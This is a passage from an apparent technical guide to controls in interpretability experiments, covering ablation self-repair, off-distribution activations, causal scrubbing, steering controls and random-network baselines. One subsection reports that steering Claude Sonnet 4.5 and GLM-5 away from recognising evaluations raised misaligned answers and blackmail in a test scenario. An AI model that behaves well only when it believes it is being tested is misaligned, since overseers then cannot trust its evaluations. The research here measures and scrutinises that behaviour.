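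McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, ablating a layer did less damage than its direct effect suggested, even though ablation also deprives later layers of their input and so should do at least as much. In some examples, a later attention layer contributed more after an earlier one was removed, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Experimenters can check for such compensation by recording every later layer's direct effect before and after the ablation and adding up the changes.

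In the OR network, both copies of the input were always active. A backup may instead do almost nothing until the main component is removed, so ablating only the backup does not reveal its role. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore describes a search that removes the main components first, then looks for others whose ablation has become more damaging. On the indirect-object task, this search found the backup heads that earlier researchers had documented. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that in Pythia-410M the backup response grew as researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one, while heads that suppress copying became almost inactive. Such responses do not seem to be explained by a general disturbance to the model. In a vision model, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that compensation depended on what the removed block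 had computed, not on the size of the edit.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that apparent repair after an ablation is an influence that was already there before it. They studied four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these core neurons from its normal value (λ = 1), through no signal (λ = 0), to its value for the opposite answer (λ = −1). At each strength, they measured how much other units in later layers supported the answer.

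A dormant backup should stay at its resting level until the signal becomes weak enough, and then switch on. A counterweight, which always pushes against the core neurons in proportion to their signal, should instead follow a straight line:

support = c + γλ

where c is the support that does not depend on the core neurons, and γ is negative. Of the 81 units they could test, 68 had a slope that reliably differed from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the core neurons. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9 per cent of each unit's range. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the edit could reach also followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights.

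These results favour counterweights over switches, although other smooth curves might fit as well. Ahmad and colleagues studied one main task and selected units whose weights were related to words for truth and falsity, so their counts do not measure how common counterweights are in general.

The difference affects what a weak ablation result means. In the cities example, a head added 2 units to the gap, but ablating it reduced the gap by only 0.6. If a dormant backup supplied the other 1.4, the unedited model relied on the head for all 2 units, and the ablation understates the head's importance. If a counterweight was already subtracting 1.4 in response to the head, the head's net contribution was only 0.6, so the ablation result is correct and the direct effect overstates the head's importance.

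Some compensation may also come from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before components read it, so removing one contribution can enlarge the others. Ahmad and colleagues report that *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes part of self-repair to this rescaling. In their own four models, rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response they examined.

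### Activations the network never produces

A network's response to an activation that no input could produce may reveal little about how the network normally works. Even swapping one coordinate between two natural activations can produce such an activation. If natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

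In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common methods moved activations measurably outside their natural distribution: adding an average difference between two groups, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and patching along directions from distributed alignment search. Some experiments go further by multiplying features by as much as 15, and Shih and colleagues found steering vectors that were much too large.

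A small network from Grant and colleagues shows how this can mislead. It has three hidden units that output only positive values, and it classifies an input as A if their sum is above zero. Classes A and B each have two natural activations. The researcher subtracts the average B activation from the average A activation and adds the difference to each B activation.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
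|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to "A", but the first works only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. Grant and colleagues suggest moving an edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations and checking whether the effect survives. This check is too strict here because it removes the effect of both edits, even though the second worked through a unit the network normally uses for class A. In both cases the nearest mixture is the average of the two A activations, and the network gives that average a score of 0.

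Pushing activations outside their natural range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, for instance because their response depends only on a number's sign. Grant and colleagues point out that whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. One that doesn't change a layer's output can still matter for a claim about individual weights inside the layer. A departure can also have no effect in one context and change the answer in another, so they recommend testing the same edit in varied contexts. In 2025 they had no general way to separate harmful departures from harmless ones.

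Liu and Chen found that distance from natural activations was a poor way to identify which successful patches depended on planted pathways. On the "he" or "she" task, two standard distance measures had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing. The misleading patches tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones, perhaps because a small edit was enough to trigger a planted pathway while a genuine change of answer needed a larger one.

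The check on later neurons did much better, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed neurons out of range. When only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of neuron activity with similar natural patterns helped in some models but not in others.

Researchers can also discourage such patches during the search. Liu and Chen did this in GPT-2 by adding a penalty for unusual activity in later layers. On the "he" or "she" task, the share of successes that relied mainly on planted out-of-range pathways fell from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. But when they barred the search from using the directions that carried the genuine signal, nearly all of the remaining successes relied on the planted pathways, even with the penalty.

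### Zeros, averages and values from other inputs

Ahmad and colleagues show that ablating with zero, a dataset average or a value from another input (resampling) often does more than remove the signal. Let a be a neuron's activation on one statement, a′ its activation on a matched statement with the opposite answer, and m the midpoint between them. Replacing a with a value r sets the signal to

λ = 2(r − m)/(a − a′)

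Suppose the neuron's average activation over the dataset is 2. The table shows the result for two invented pairs of statements, one with a large difference in activation and one with a small difference.

| Replacement | a = 3, a′ = 1 | a = 2.6, a′ = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | λ = −2 | λ = −12 |
| The average, 2 | λ = 0 | λ = −2 |
| 1, from another prompt | λ = −1 | λ = −7 |
| 3, from another prompt | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |

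Only one of the eight replacements removes the signal exactly. Most reverse it, some far beyond its value for the opposite answer, and one makes it three times as strong. Setting the output to zero is the riskiest choice for a component whose normal output is never near zero. Replacing it with its average removes the signal across a balanced dataset as a whole, but not for each pair. The average may also be a value that no input produces, as in Grant and colleagues' network.

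Resampling gives the component a value it takes on another input, but the result depends on which input is chosen. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts. On average, the replacements brought the ablated layer's direct effect close to zero, but the effect varied considerably between them. A value from another input may also be incompatible with the rest of the current activations.

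The choice of replacement value in an ablation can decide the conclusion. Gupta and colleagues found that ablating with zeros changed the output of their trained networks, but ablating with averages did not. An experimenter can check for this by repeating the ablation with several replacement values. If the expected effect is a gradual loss of signal, it is better to vary λ and see whether the output changes with it.

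### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, uses resampling to test a detailed hypothesis about what information each part of a network carries. The researcher replaces each part's activation with its activation on a random input that shares that information with the original input. Parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant receive activations from any random input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before, so a drop in performance from general disturbance counts against the hypothesis instead of appearing to support it.

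The developers tried this on a three-layer transformer that had learned to recognise balanced strings of up to 40 brackets. They thought that two attention heads checked for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and that a third checked whether every bracket had a partner in the right order. The string "())(" passes the first test and fails the second. If they were right, the outputs of the first two heads could be replaced with their outputs on "()()", which also has equal numbers, and the output of the third with its output on ")((", which also has brackets in the wrong order. The network should still classify the original string as unbalanced.

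They scored each hypothesis by the share of the network's performance that survived:

recovered loss = 1 − (L_scrubbed − L_original)/L_random

The prediction loss L was 0.0003 for the original network and 4.30 when the researchers shuffled its outputs at random. The first hypothesis had a loss of 0.52, so it recovered 88 per cent of the difference. A revised version, in which the first two heads also check that the string begins with an opening bracket, recovered 93 per cent. When the researchers added more detailed claims about how the heads obtained and represented their information, recovery fell to 72 per cent, so part of the explanation was wrong or missing.

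A hypothesis can score highly and still be wrong. The first hypothesis recovered 88 per cent even though it left out the check on the opening bracket, because strings that agree on one test often agree on the other. A hypothesis can also score well by permitting very few replacements. If it specifies only that the network's output reflects whether the string is balanced, it allows swaps between strings with the same correct answer and recovers 100 per cent without explaining how the network reaches that answer. A low score is also ambiguous, because outputs taken from different strings may form a combination that the network never produces.

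## Negative controls on the edit: random, matched and scrambled

Part of an edit's effect may come from general disturbance, even when the edit keeps the network within its natural range. The specificity formula, Δ(I_C) − Δ(I_0), is meant to remove that part by subtracting the effect of a matched edit from the effect of the real one. The subtraction rules out few rival explanations if the two edits share only the layer and the token, and many if they share almost everything except the variable.

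### Five control directions

In the cities example, adding a multiple of the direction v on the Louvre prompt raised the Rome–Paris gap by 5, from −4 to +1. The experimenter could instead add any of these five directions (the results are invented).

| Direction added instead of v | What it shares with the real edit | Rival explanation it removes | Change in the gap | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
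| Random, of any length | Layer, token and operation | Adding anything at this point has the effect | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Random, of equal length | The same, and the size | Any push of this size has the effect | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Random, of equal length and matched to the spread of the activations | The same, and the usual pattern of variation | Any push in a direction in which activations normally vary has the effect | 1.5 | 3.5 |
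| A real direction for another concept, of equal length | The size, and a meaning for the model | Any direction that the model uses has the effect | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Fitted to scrambled labels, of equal length | The size, the data and the fitting procedure | The procedure finds an effective direction whatever the labels | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The experimenter makes a random vector by drawing each coordinate from a normal distribution and rescaling the result to the length of v. In d dimensions, its cosine similarity to any fixed direction is typically about 1/√d in magnitude, or 0.016 for 4,000 dimensions, so it has almost no component along v. Matching the length is the minimum requirement for steering experiments, including those on function vectors, which researchers build to represent a whole task such as translation.

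Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and later layers may ignore the quiet ones. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and another a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary random direction is as likely to point along the quiet coordinate as along the busy one, which makes it a weak control. The remedy is to draw it from the activations' own covariance matrix Σ:

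r = Σ^(1/2) z / ‖Σ^(1/2) z‖

Here z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. With the two coordinates above, half the directions drawn this way lie within 6 degrees of the busy coordinate.

A matched random direction may not represent any concept in the model, so another control uses a direction for a concept unrelated to the claim, such as whether a text is formal. If the claim is about location, a direction for countries would be a poor choice because it also carries information about location.

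For the scrambled control, suppose the experimenter computed the direction v as the average activation for Roman landmarks minus the average for Parisian ones. Scrambling shuffles the city labels and repeats the calculation on the same activations, so each group mixes landmarks from both cities. The matched control instead uses another concept's direction. Neither control is strictly stronger, since a scrambled direction may have no clear meaning and another concept's direction comes from different data. Running both tests more explanations than running either alone.

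It also helps to calculate the share of the effect that the control reproduces, |Δ(I_0)|/|Δ(I_C)|. For the scrambled direction, this is 2.6/5, or 52 per cent. A specificity of 2.4 may be reliably above zero even though more than half of the effect does not depend on the labels.

### Random directions with real effects

Comparing an edit only with the unedited model, as experimenters sometimes do, is safe only if random directions have no effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a random direction that had a considerable effect. They asked OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model, to write long stories, and had another language model identify and label the main events. An event counted as social if it changed the relations between characters. Unsteered stories had about nine main events, nearly four of them social.

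Jung and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the next event would be social, and used its weights as a steering direction. They added or subtracted this direction at every step as the model wrote stories. As a control, they added one random vector of equal length, perpendicular to the probe's direction. Each condition had 100 stories. The table gives the change in the share of social events in percentage points. Steering strength is measured in standard deviations of the activations along the probe's direction.

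| Strength | Direction added | Direction subtracted | Random vector added | Added, minus random | Subtracted, minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +5.9 | −5.6 | −2.8 | +8.6 | −2.9 |
| 8 | +3.6 | −13.7 | −3.1 | +6.7 | −10.6 |
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 | +23.7 | −17.8 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 | +33.9 | −24.9 |

At the two highest strengths, the random vector lowered the share of social events by 6.6 and 7.8 points, and neither 95 per cent interval included zero. At strength 16, subtracting the direction seems to have a larger effect than adding it when the baseline is unsteered stories (24.4 points against 17.1), but a smaller one when the baseline is the random vector (17.8 against 23.7). The direction passes against either baseline, but without the control, a weaker direction that lowered the share by 7 points could have looked successful.

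The real direction also causes some general disturbance. Its effect at strength 16 can be split as in the test of adding and subtracting a vector, which gives 20.7 points that reverse with the vector's sign and a shared part of −3.6 points that stays the same. The shared part is smaller than the random vector's effect, so a different random vector might have had a smaller effect too. Jung and colleagues drew only one random vector, which is too few to establish how random directions behave in general.

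Other random vectors have almost no effect. A reader of *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* replicated its experiment and scored the steered model on several personality traits. The original vector lowered agreeableness from 77 to 62, while the score with a Gaussian random vector was 78. The original vector raised power-seeking from 19 to 33, and the random one raised it to 24. The random vector's increase was 5 points, compared with 14 for the original, though a 5-point difference may be noise. A control can therefore look inert on one measure but not on another, so the experimenter has to run it on the measure that the claim is about.

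### Vectors that suppress signs of knowing about a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave well only because it is being tested. Developers have therefore tried steering models away from this recognition to see whether they behave worse. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. It steered along SAE features related to evaluations and along directions from contrasting pairs of sentences, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real. Steering made the model say less often that it was being tested, and sometimes made it give more misaligned answers.

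The model may have behaved better before steering because it recognised the test. Alternatively, the steering may have damaged the model or pushed it towards misbehaviour in some other way. Steering with vectors unrelated to testing can help separate these explanations.

A team at the UK government's AI Security Institute ran such controls on GLM-5, a large open model. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* describes the experiment, which followed the method in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the developer's report on that model's capabilities and safety tests. For each pair of contrasting sentences, the team took the difference between the model's activations and added it at every layer while the model worked through a scenario that gave it a chance to blackmail someone. Some pairs contrasted a test with real use. The control pairs had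 nothing to do with testing; one put a book on the bottom shelf in one sentence and on the top shelf in the other.

The book vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector designed to suppress awareness of the test. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to none, and the model often said that it was in an evaluation. The book vector would therefore have passed a test of whether adding and subtracting the same vector have opposite effects. Increasing the steering strength did not always increase the effect.

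The result undermines the claim that the effect is specific to vectors about testing. It does not refute the idea that GLM-5 behaves better when it recognises a test, because the book vector also changed how often the model said it was being tested. A negative control should not affect the claimed mechanism, but the book vector apparently did. Both vectors may have affected blackmail through the model's awareness of the test, or both may have separately affected blackmail and how often the model said it was being tested.

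The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably show a real change in behaviour under testing, but recommends caution about safety claims based on steering. Smith's article, which is AI-generated, gives no blackmail rates, so the comparison is only rough. A stronger design would build many control vectors from unrelated pairs and check whether the test-related vectors fall outside the controls' spread.

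### Why equal length does not mean equal size

Giving every direction a length of 1 makes the edits equal in size only when the experimenter adds a fixed amount of each. For a direction v of length 1, the distance that the activation moves is:

- steering: |α|
- ablation: |h·v|
- patching along v: |(h′ − h)·v|

The second and third depend on the activations. Suppose h has length 60 in a space of 3,600 dimensions. Its component along a random direction will typically be about 60/√3,600 = 1, while its component along a direction that the model uses for cities might be 12. Ablating the city direction then moves the activation 12 times as far as ablating the random one, so a larger effect on the output would not be surprising.

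Patching along a direction v tends to worsen the imbalance in size between the real edit and the random control. Researchers often fit v to the difference between two runs, so the activation difference h′ − h is large along v almost by construction, while its component along a random direction is small.

The experimenter can audit the control with one extra line of code that records the size of every edit, divides the control's size by the real edit's size on the same prompt, and reports the median. A ratio well below 1 means the control was too gentle, which biases the comparison towards the claim, while a ratio well above 1 biases it against the claim.

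The experimenter can also make the edits the same size. In the example above, subtracting (h·v)r from the activation instead of (h·r)r makes the random edit move it by 12 units too. But this edit is no longer an ablation, because it changes the component along r from 1 to −11 instead of removing it. The network may never produce such a value. If the effects are small enough to grow in proportion to the edit, the experimenter can keep the original ablation and divide each effect by the size of its edit.

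Edits of equal size can disturb the model by different amounts, because later layers respond more strongly to some directions. Luo and colleagues controlled for this in *SteerCheck* by choosing comparison directions that changed the output equally on neutral prompts.

### Matched components and misplaced edits

The control for a claim about specific components should be random components of the same type from the same layers, because attention heads and MLP neurons have very different effects, and early and late layers may too.

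Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, used a random control in six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The models could call external tools, such as a search engine, and sometimes called one when no suitable tool was available. Ke and colleagues ranked MLP neurons by how much they contributed to the residual stream, and selected the top 3 per cent in failed responses and the top 3 per cent in correct ones. In each layer, they averaged the selected neurons' contributions in correct responses, subtracted the average for failed responses, and used the difference to steer the models. For the control, they picked the same number of neurons at random in each layer and repeated the calculation.

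When Qwen3-4B had no tools, it tried to call one on 53 per cent of prompts. Steering with the selected neurons lowered this to 11 per cent, while steering with the random neurons raised it to 58 per cent. In Qwen3-14B, the rate fell from 42 per cent to 2 per cent with the selected neurons and to 24 per cent with the random ones, so the random neurons produced almost half the reduction that the selected neurons did.

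These figures come from one random selection each. Ke and colleagues later drew five selections for Qwen3-4B, at twice the strength and including prompts with an unsuitable tool. The random neurons lowered the rate of unnecessary calls from 27 to 17 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 12 points between selections. The real neurons lowered it to 0.6 per cent. The first draw had not shown that random neurons have a substantial average effect.

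One reason is that this control keeps the labels. The direction for the random neurons is still the difference between correct and failed responses, and Ke and colleagues acknowledge that random neurons may encode that difference. The control can show that the selected neurons work better than others in the same layers, but testing whether the difference between correct and failed responses matters requires scrambled labels.

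An edit can also have the right content at the wrong time. Ke and colleagues built a system that steers only when a detector predicts a mistake, either an unnecessary call or a missing one. They tested its two parts separately, first by applying the real edits to a shuffled selection of prompts, and then by adding random vectors on the prompts that the detector had chosen. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

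| Condition | Unnecessary calls | Required calls made |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27.1% | 75.6% |
| Real edits on the chosen prompts | 3.4% | 91.1% |
| Real edits on shuffled prompts | 24.3% | 71.1% |
| Random vectors on the chosen prompts | 5.6% | 80.0% |

Shuffling which prompts were edited kept the number of edits the same but removed most of the benefit, so the system works by intervening on the right prompts. (In a long response, an experimenter could shuffle which tokens are edited in the same way.) The direction of the edit mattered much less for unnecessary calls, where random vectors produced 21.5 of the 23.7 points of improvement. The remaining 2.2 points correspond to 4 of 177 prompts. Perhaps almost any edit is enough to stop a call that the model shouldn't make. For required calls, 11.1 of the 15.5 points depended on the direction, but this was only 5 of 45 prompts.

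Ke and colleagues conclude that both the choice of prompts and the direction matter. Results from two of the other models support this conclusion more clearly. In Qwen3-14B, the real edits reduced unnecessary calls from 21.5 to 1.7 per cent, while random vectors reduced them to 14.7 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the real edits reduced them from 11.7 to 5.2 per cent, and random vectors had no benefit.

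### A misleading cue and three kinds of evidence

*What Would Falsify It?*, the study in which a "domain expert" endorsed wrong options, used a different control for each kind of evidence. The table shows how often the expert's sentence changed the answer across 2,116 questions, and how often the model's later explanation attributed the answer to the expert.

| Model | Rise in choosing the expert's option (percentage points) | Explanations that attribute the answer to the expert |
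|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 | 1.4% |

To test whether the explanation still depended on the expert's choice, Eftekharizadeh stated in every prompt that the model had picked the expert's original option and asked why. An edit could therefore change the explanation but not the answer. The output measure was

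Δ = ⟨p* − p, u⟩ / ⟨p′ − p, u⟩

where p contains the probabilities of the explanation's first token, p* the same probabilities after the edit, and p′ those when the expert names a different wrong option. The vector u is the difference in log-probabilities between the two versions of the prompt. A Δ of 1 means that the edit moved the output as far as rewriting the expert's sentence would.

The first kind of evidence was a small set of important components. In Qwen3-1.7B, the top 24 components recovered 2.42 times as much of the cue's effect on the explanation as random components of the same type in the same layers. On a separate set of questions the ratio was 1.85, below the minimum of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had fixed beforehand. The effect was 0.57 times its standard deviation, also below the minimum of 2. The ranking had worked on the answering run, where the cue's effect was large, but the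 cue's effect on the explanation was too weak for the ranking to work there.

The second kind of evidence was the effect of copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run, with a copy from the run with the other option as the control. If Δ_X and Δ_X′ are the effects of the two copies, they split into

generic part = (Δ_X + Δ_X′)/2

specific part = (Δ_X′ − Δ_X)/2

With the effects given earlier, 0.194 and 0.189, the generic part is about 0.19 and the specific part about −0.003. Eftekharizadeh traced the generic part to a misalignment that put activations from the expert's sentence on the tokens of the question. A neutral sentence with the same number of tokens fixed this, and both parts were then indistinguishable from zero. When the expert instead recommended an option "(Z)" that did not exist, the generic part was −0.053, with an interval that excluded zero, and the specific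 part was 0.001. Apparently, an absurd sentence can change the output in a way that reveals nothing about how the model uses the expert's choice.

The third kind of evidence was a direction from which the expert's option could be read. Eftekharizadeh modelled each activation as the sum of a part for the question, a part for the option the expert named, and noise. The direction from option X to option X′ was the difference between the two option parts, scaled to length 1. Eftekharizadeh fitted the direction on four-fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest by either erasing the activation's component along it or replacing that component with the one from the run with the other option.

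Eftekharizadeh used two control directions. One was random and matched to the covariance of the activations. The other came from the same fitting procedure, but with the option labels scrambled separately for each training question. To pass, the real direction needed a reliable effect, and the upper confidence bound on the share of that effect that a control reproduced had to be below 50 per cent. The control's effect also had to be small in absolute terms, which it was in every case.

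The effect was strongest in Llama-3.2-3B, where the direction recovered the expert's option with an R² of 0.95. The ranges in the table cover three random seeds.

| Direction erased in Llama-3.2-3B | Effect, as a share of rewriting the expert's sentence | Median size of the edit, relative to the real one |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the real labels | 0.28% | 1 |
| Random, matched to the covariance | −0.10% to −0.03% | About 1.9 |
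| Fitted to scrambled labels | 0.17% to 0.22% | 0.83 to 1.04 |

The real direction had a clearly larger effect than the random one in all three seeds, even though the random edits were almost twice as large. But the scrambled directions reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the real direction's effect with edits of about the same size, so the real direction failed the test. If Eftekharizadeh had used only the random control, the effect would have looked specific to the expert's option. The real direction still had a reliably larger effect than the scrambled one in two of the three seeds, so there may be a small specific effect of around 0.1 per cent.

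The scrambled control may have been too strict. Each scrambled direction is a weighted sum of the same activation differences as the real one, and about 95 per cent of the variation in those differences comes from the options. With at most seven options, that variation fits into six dimensions. A scrambled direction therefore probably still points along some mixture of options, and erasing it could remove part of what the model uses. Eftekharizadeh also points out that scrambling gave the fit three to four times as many distinct pairs of options. The result is good evidence that most of the effect does not depend on having the right direction for a particular pair, but weaker evidence that the expert's choice has no effect on the explanation.

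Of the other two models in the main experiment, Qwen3-1.7B showed no measurable effect from the real direction. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the component had a statistically detectable effect of about 0.01 per cent, but the effect did not pass the comparison with the controls.

Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh added later, was the only model to pass. Erasing the direction had no reliable effect, but replacing the component moved the output by 0.047 per cent of the natural change, with an interval from 0.020 to 0.075. Across all three seeds, the scrambled directions reproduced 16 to 23 per cent of this effect and the random ones 1 to 4 per cent. Two explanations other than the model using the expert's option have not been ruled out.

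One problem is that the scrambled edits were only 0.36 to 0.39 times as large as the real ones, and the random edits about 0.08 times as large. Eftekharizadeh did not rescale them. If effects this small grow in proportion to the edit, full-size scrambled edits would have reproduced roughly 40 to 65 per cent of the real effect. That is close to or above the 50 per cent limit, so the result might not pass if the edits were equal in size.

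The other is that the direction may encode whether the expert agreed with the model's stated answer instead of which option the expert named, and neither control can separate the two. An experiment could separate them by comparing two expert sentences that name different options, neither of which is the model's answer. The named option would then change while the disagreement stayed the same.

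## Negative controls on the network and the method

Random and scrambled directions change the edit but not the trained network. Researchers can also keep the analysis and remove the learned mechanism it is supposed to find. They run the same probe, SAE or search on a network with random weights, on meaningless labels, or with the tool's main part left random. If the control also produces a convincing explanation, the original explanation is poor evidence that the network learned anything.

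### A dead salmon, random weights and random labels

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts, the standard analysis of the time found points in the fish's brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many points without correcting for the number of tests. At a threshold of 0.05, testing 10,000 points that contain only noise produces about 500 false positives.

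A network with random weights can serve as a negative control, as the salmon did. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues used such networks to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its classification. Some maps still looked plausible after the researchers randomised the weights, so their plausibility was not evidence that they showed what the network had learned.

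Probes have a further problem, which is that a powerful probe can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeping it for all occurrences of that word. "Cat" might always get label 7 and "run" always label 2. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising which label goes with which word. They then calculated

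selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In a hypothetical example, a linear probe predicts parts of speech with 95 per cent accuracy and random labels with 70 per cent, while a larger probe reaches 96 and 92 per cent. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is 25 points for the linear probe and 4 for the larger one. The larger probe is slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but it can memorise almost any labelling, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about what the activations encode.

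Shuffling the labels separately for every example would not have revealed this. No probe can predict such labels on new examples, so both probes would have scored at chance.

### What each control removes

| Control | What it keeps | What a surviving result does not depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise all the weights | The architecture, the data and the analysis | Anything the network learned |
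| Randomise the layers but keep the real embeddings | The learned vector for each token as well | What the layers learned |
| Randomise one block of layers | The rest of the trained network | What that block learned |
| Use a partly trained checkpoint | What the network learned early on | Later training |
| Rotate the activations at random | All distances and angles between activations | The individual neurons |
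| Shuffle the labels | The trained network and its activations | The match between activations and labels |
| Freeze a random part of the tool | The network, the data and the rest of the tool | What the tool learned in that part |

Suppose a probe can read a landmark's city from the activations in layer 12. If it works equally well when the layers are random but the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) are trained, the city was already readable from the landmark's name. If it works when the embeddings are random too, the network's training contributed nothing, and the probe itself must have learned which words go with which city. It would then fail on landmarks whose names share no words with the training examples.

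The control also has to suit the method. A linear probe performs the same on rotated activations as on the originals, so a random rotation is useless for testing it, but a random rotation is a good test of a claim about single neurons. Rotating activations, shuffling labels or randomising one block doesn't require retraining the network.

### Probes that beat guessing but not a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes three probe experiments that compared a trained model with 100 randomised copies. The models were Pythia-160M and BERT, an early language model. Both are small by current standards. The p-value was the share of randomised copies that did at least as well as the trained model.

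| What the probe predicted | Activations | What was random in the copies | Trained model against guessing | Trained model against the random copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT, averaged over the text | All weights | Every layer far better | No layer reliably better |
| Each word's part of speech | BERT, one token at a time | All weights | Better | Only the middle layers reliably better |
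| A place's latitude and longitude | Pythia-160M, averaged over the name | The layers, but not the embeddings | Far better, even at the embeddings | The final layers reliably better |

The random copies of BERT could do well at sentiment because they still gave each word its own vector. Let e_w be a random vector of length 1 for word w, and let the probe's direction u be the sum of the vectors for 10 favourable words minus the sum for 10 unfavourable ones. If x is the sum of the vectors of all the words in a review, then

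u·x = favourable words − unfavourable words + noise

BERT's activations have 768 dimensions. For a review of 100 different words, the noise has a standard deviation of about √(20 × 100/768) ≈ 1.6, so a review with five more favourable words than unfavourable ones would stand out from the noise. Random layers distort these vectors but do not erase them.

Similarly, a part-of-speech probe can label "the" correctly just by recognising the word, because "the" is always an article. It needs context only for words such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb.

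For places, the probe explained about 45 per cent of the variation in coordinates from the embeddings alone, and about 38 per cent after the embeddings had passed through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the final layers the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation among the random copies, which is overwhelming evidence that there is a difference, but not that it is large. The random copies all scored nearly the same, so even a small improvement amounts to many standard deviations.

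A trained network that fails to beat a random one may still contain the information being tested for. In the sentiment experiment, the trained and random networks both did better than guessing, so the activations of both contained information about sentiment. The comparison measures only how much more readable training made that information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about the layers that failed on parts of speech.

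The sentiment result may also partly reflect low power. The probes used 1,000 sentences, and the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers without becoming statistically reliable. A positive control would help, using a variable that the model certainly computes but a probe cannot read from the words alone. For example, "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words, so their word vectors have the same sum.

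### Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

Researchers often judge an SAE by whether its features are easy to describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether this measure depends on what the transformer has learned in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three randomised versions of each. The first version had all its weights drawn at random to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. The second was randomised in the same way but kept the trained embeddings. The third used the model's published weights from before training.

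They also ran the trained models on noise. They replaced each token's embedding with a new random vector every time the token occurred, so "Paris" had a different vector each time.

For 100 features from each SAE, the language model Llama-3.1-70B wrote a description based on text that activated the feature. It then judged whether the tokens marked in further examples were the ones that activated the feature. Heap and colleagues scored these judgements by AUROC, where random guessing gives 0.5.

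In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise version stayed close to 0.5, so not every SAE scores highly on this measure. The noise version's transformer layers were fully trained, but its features became impossible to describe once tokens no longer had consistent embeddings. High scores therefore seem to depend largely on regularities in the text, which a random transformer preserves.

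Heap and colleagues looked for a measure that would separate the trained models from the random ones. They calculated how widely a feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

where p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, in the examples that activate it most. A feature that responds only to "Paris" has H = 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has H = log 8 ≈ 2.1. In the trained models, H rose from layer to layer. In the randomised models it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way, so many of their features were probably detectors for one or a few tokens. Such features are very easy to describe.

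A high H and an accurate description together are better evidence than a high H alone that a feature represents something more abstract than a word. The noise version had consistently high values of H, but its features responded to many tokens without any describable pattern.

One defence of SAEs is that they may be describing the random transformers correctly. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that a random network still performs a simple computation, such as preserving the sparse structure of its input, and that an SAE might describe this faithfully. On that view, the mistake is to treat the SAE's description as evidence that the network has learned something.

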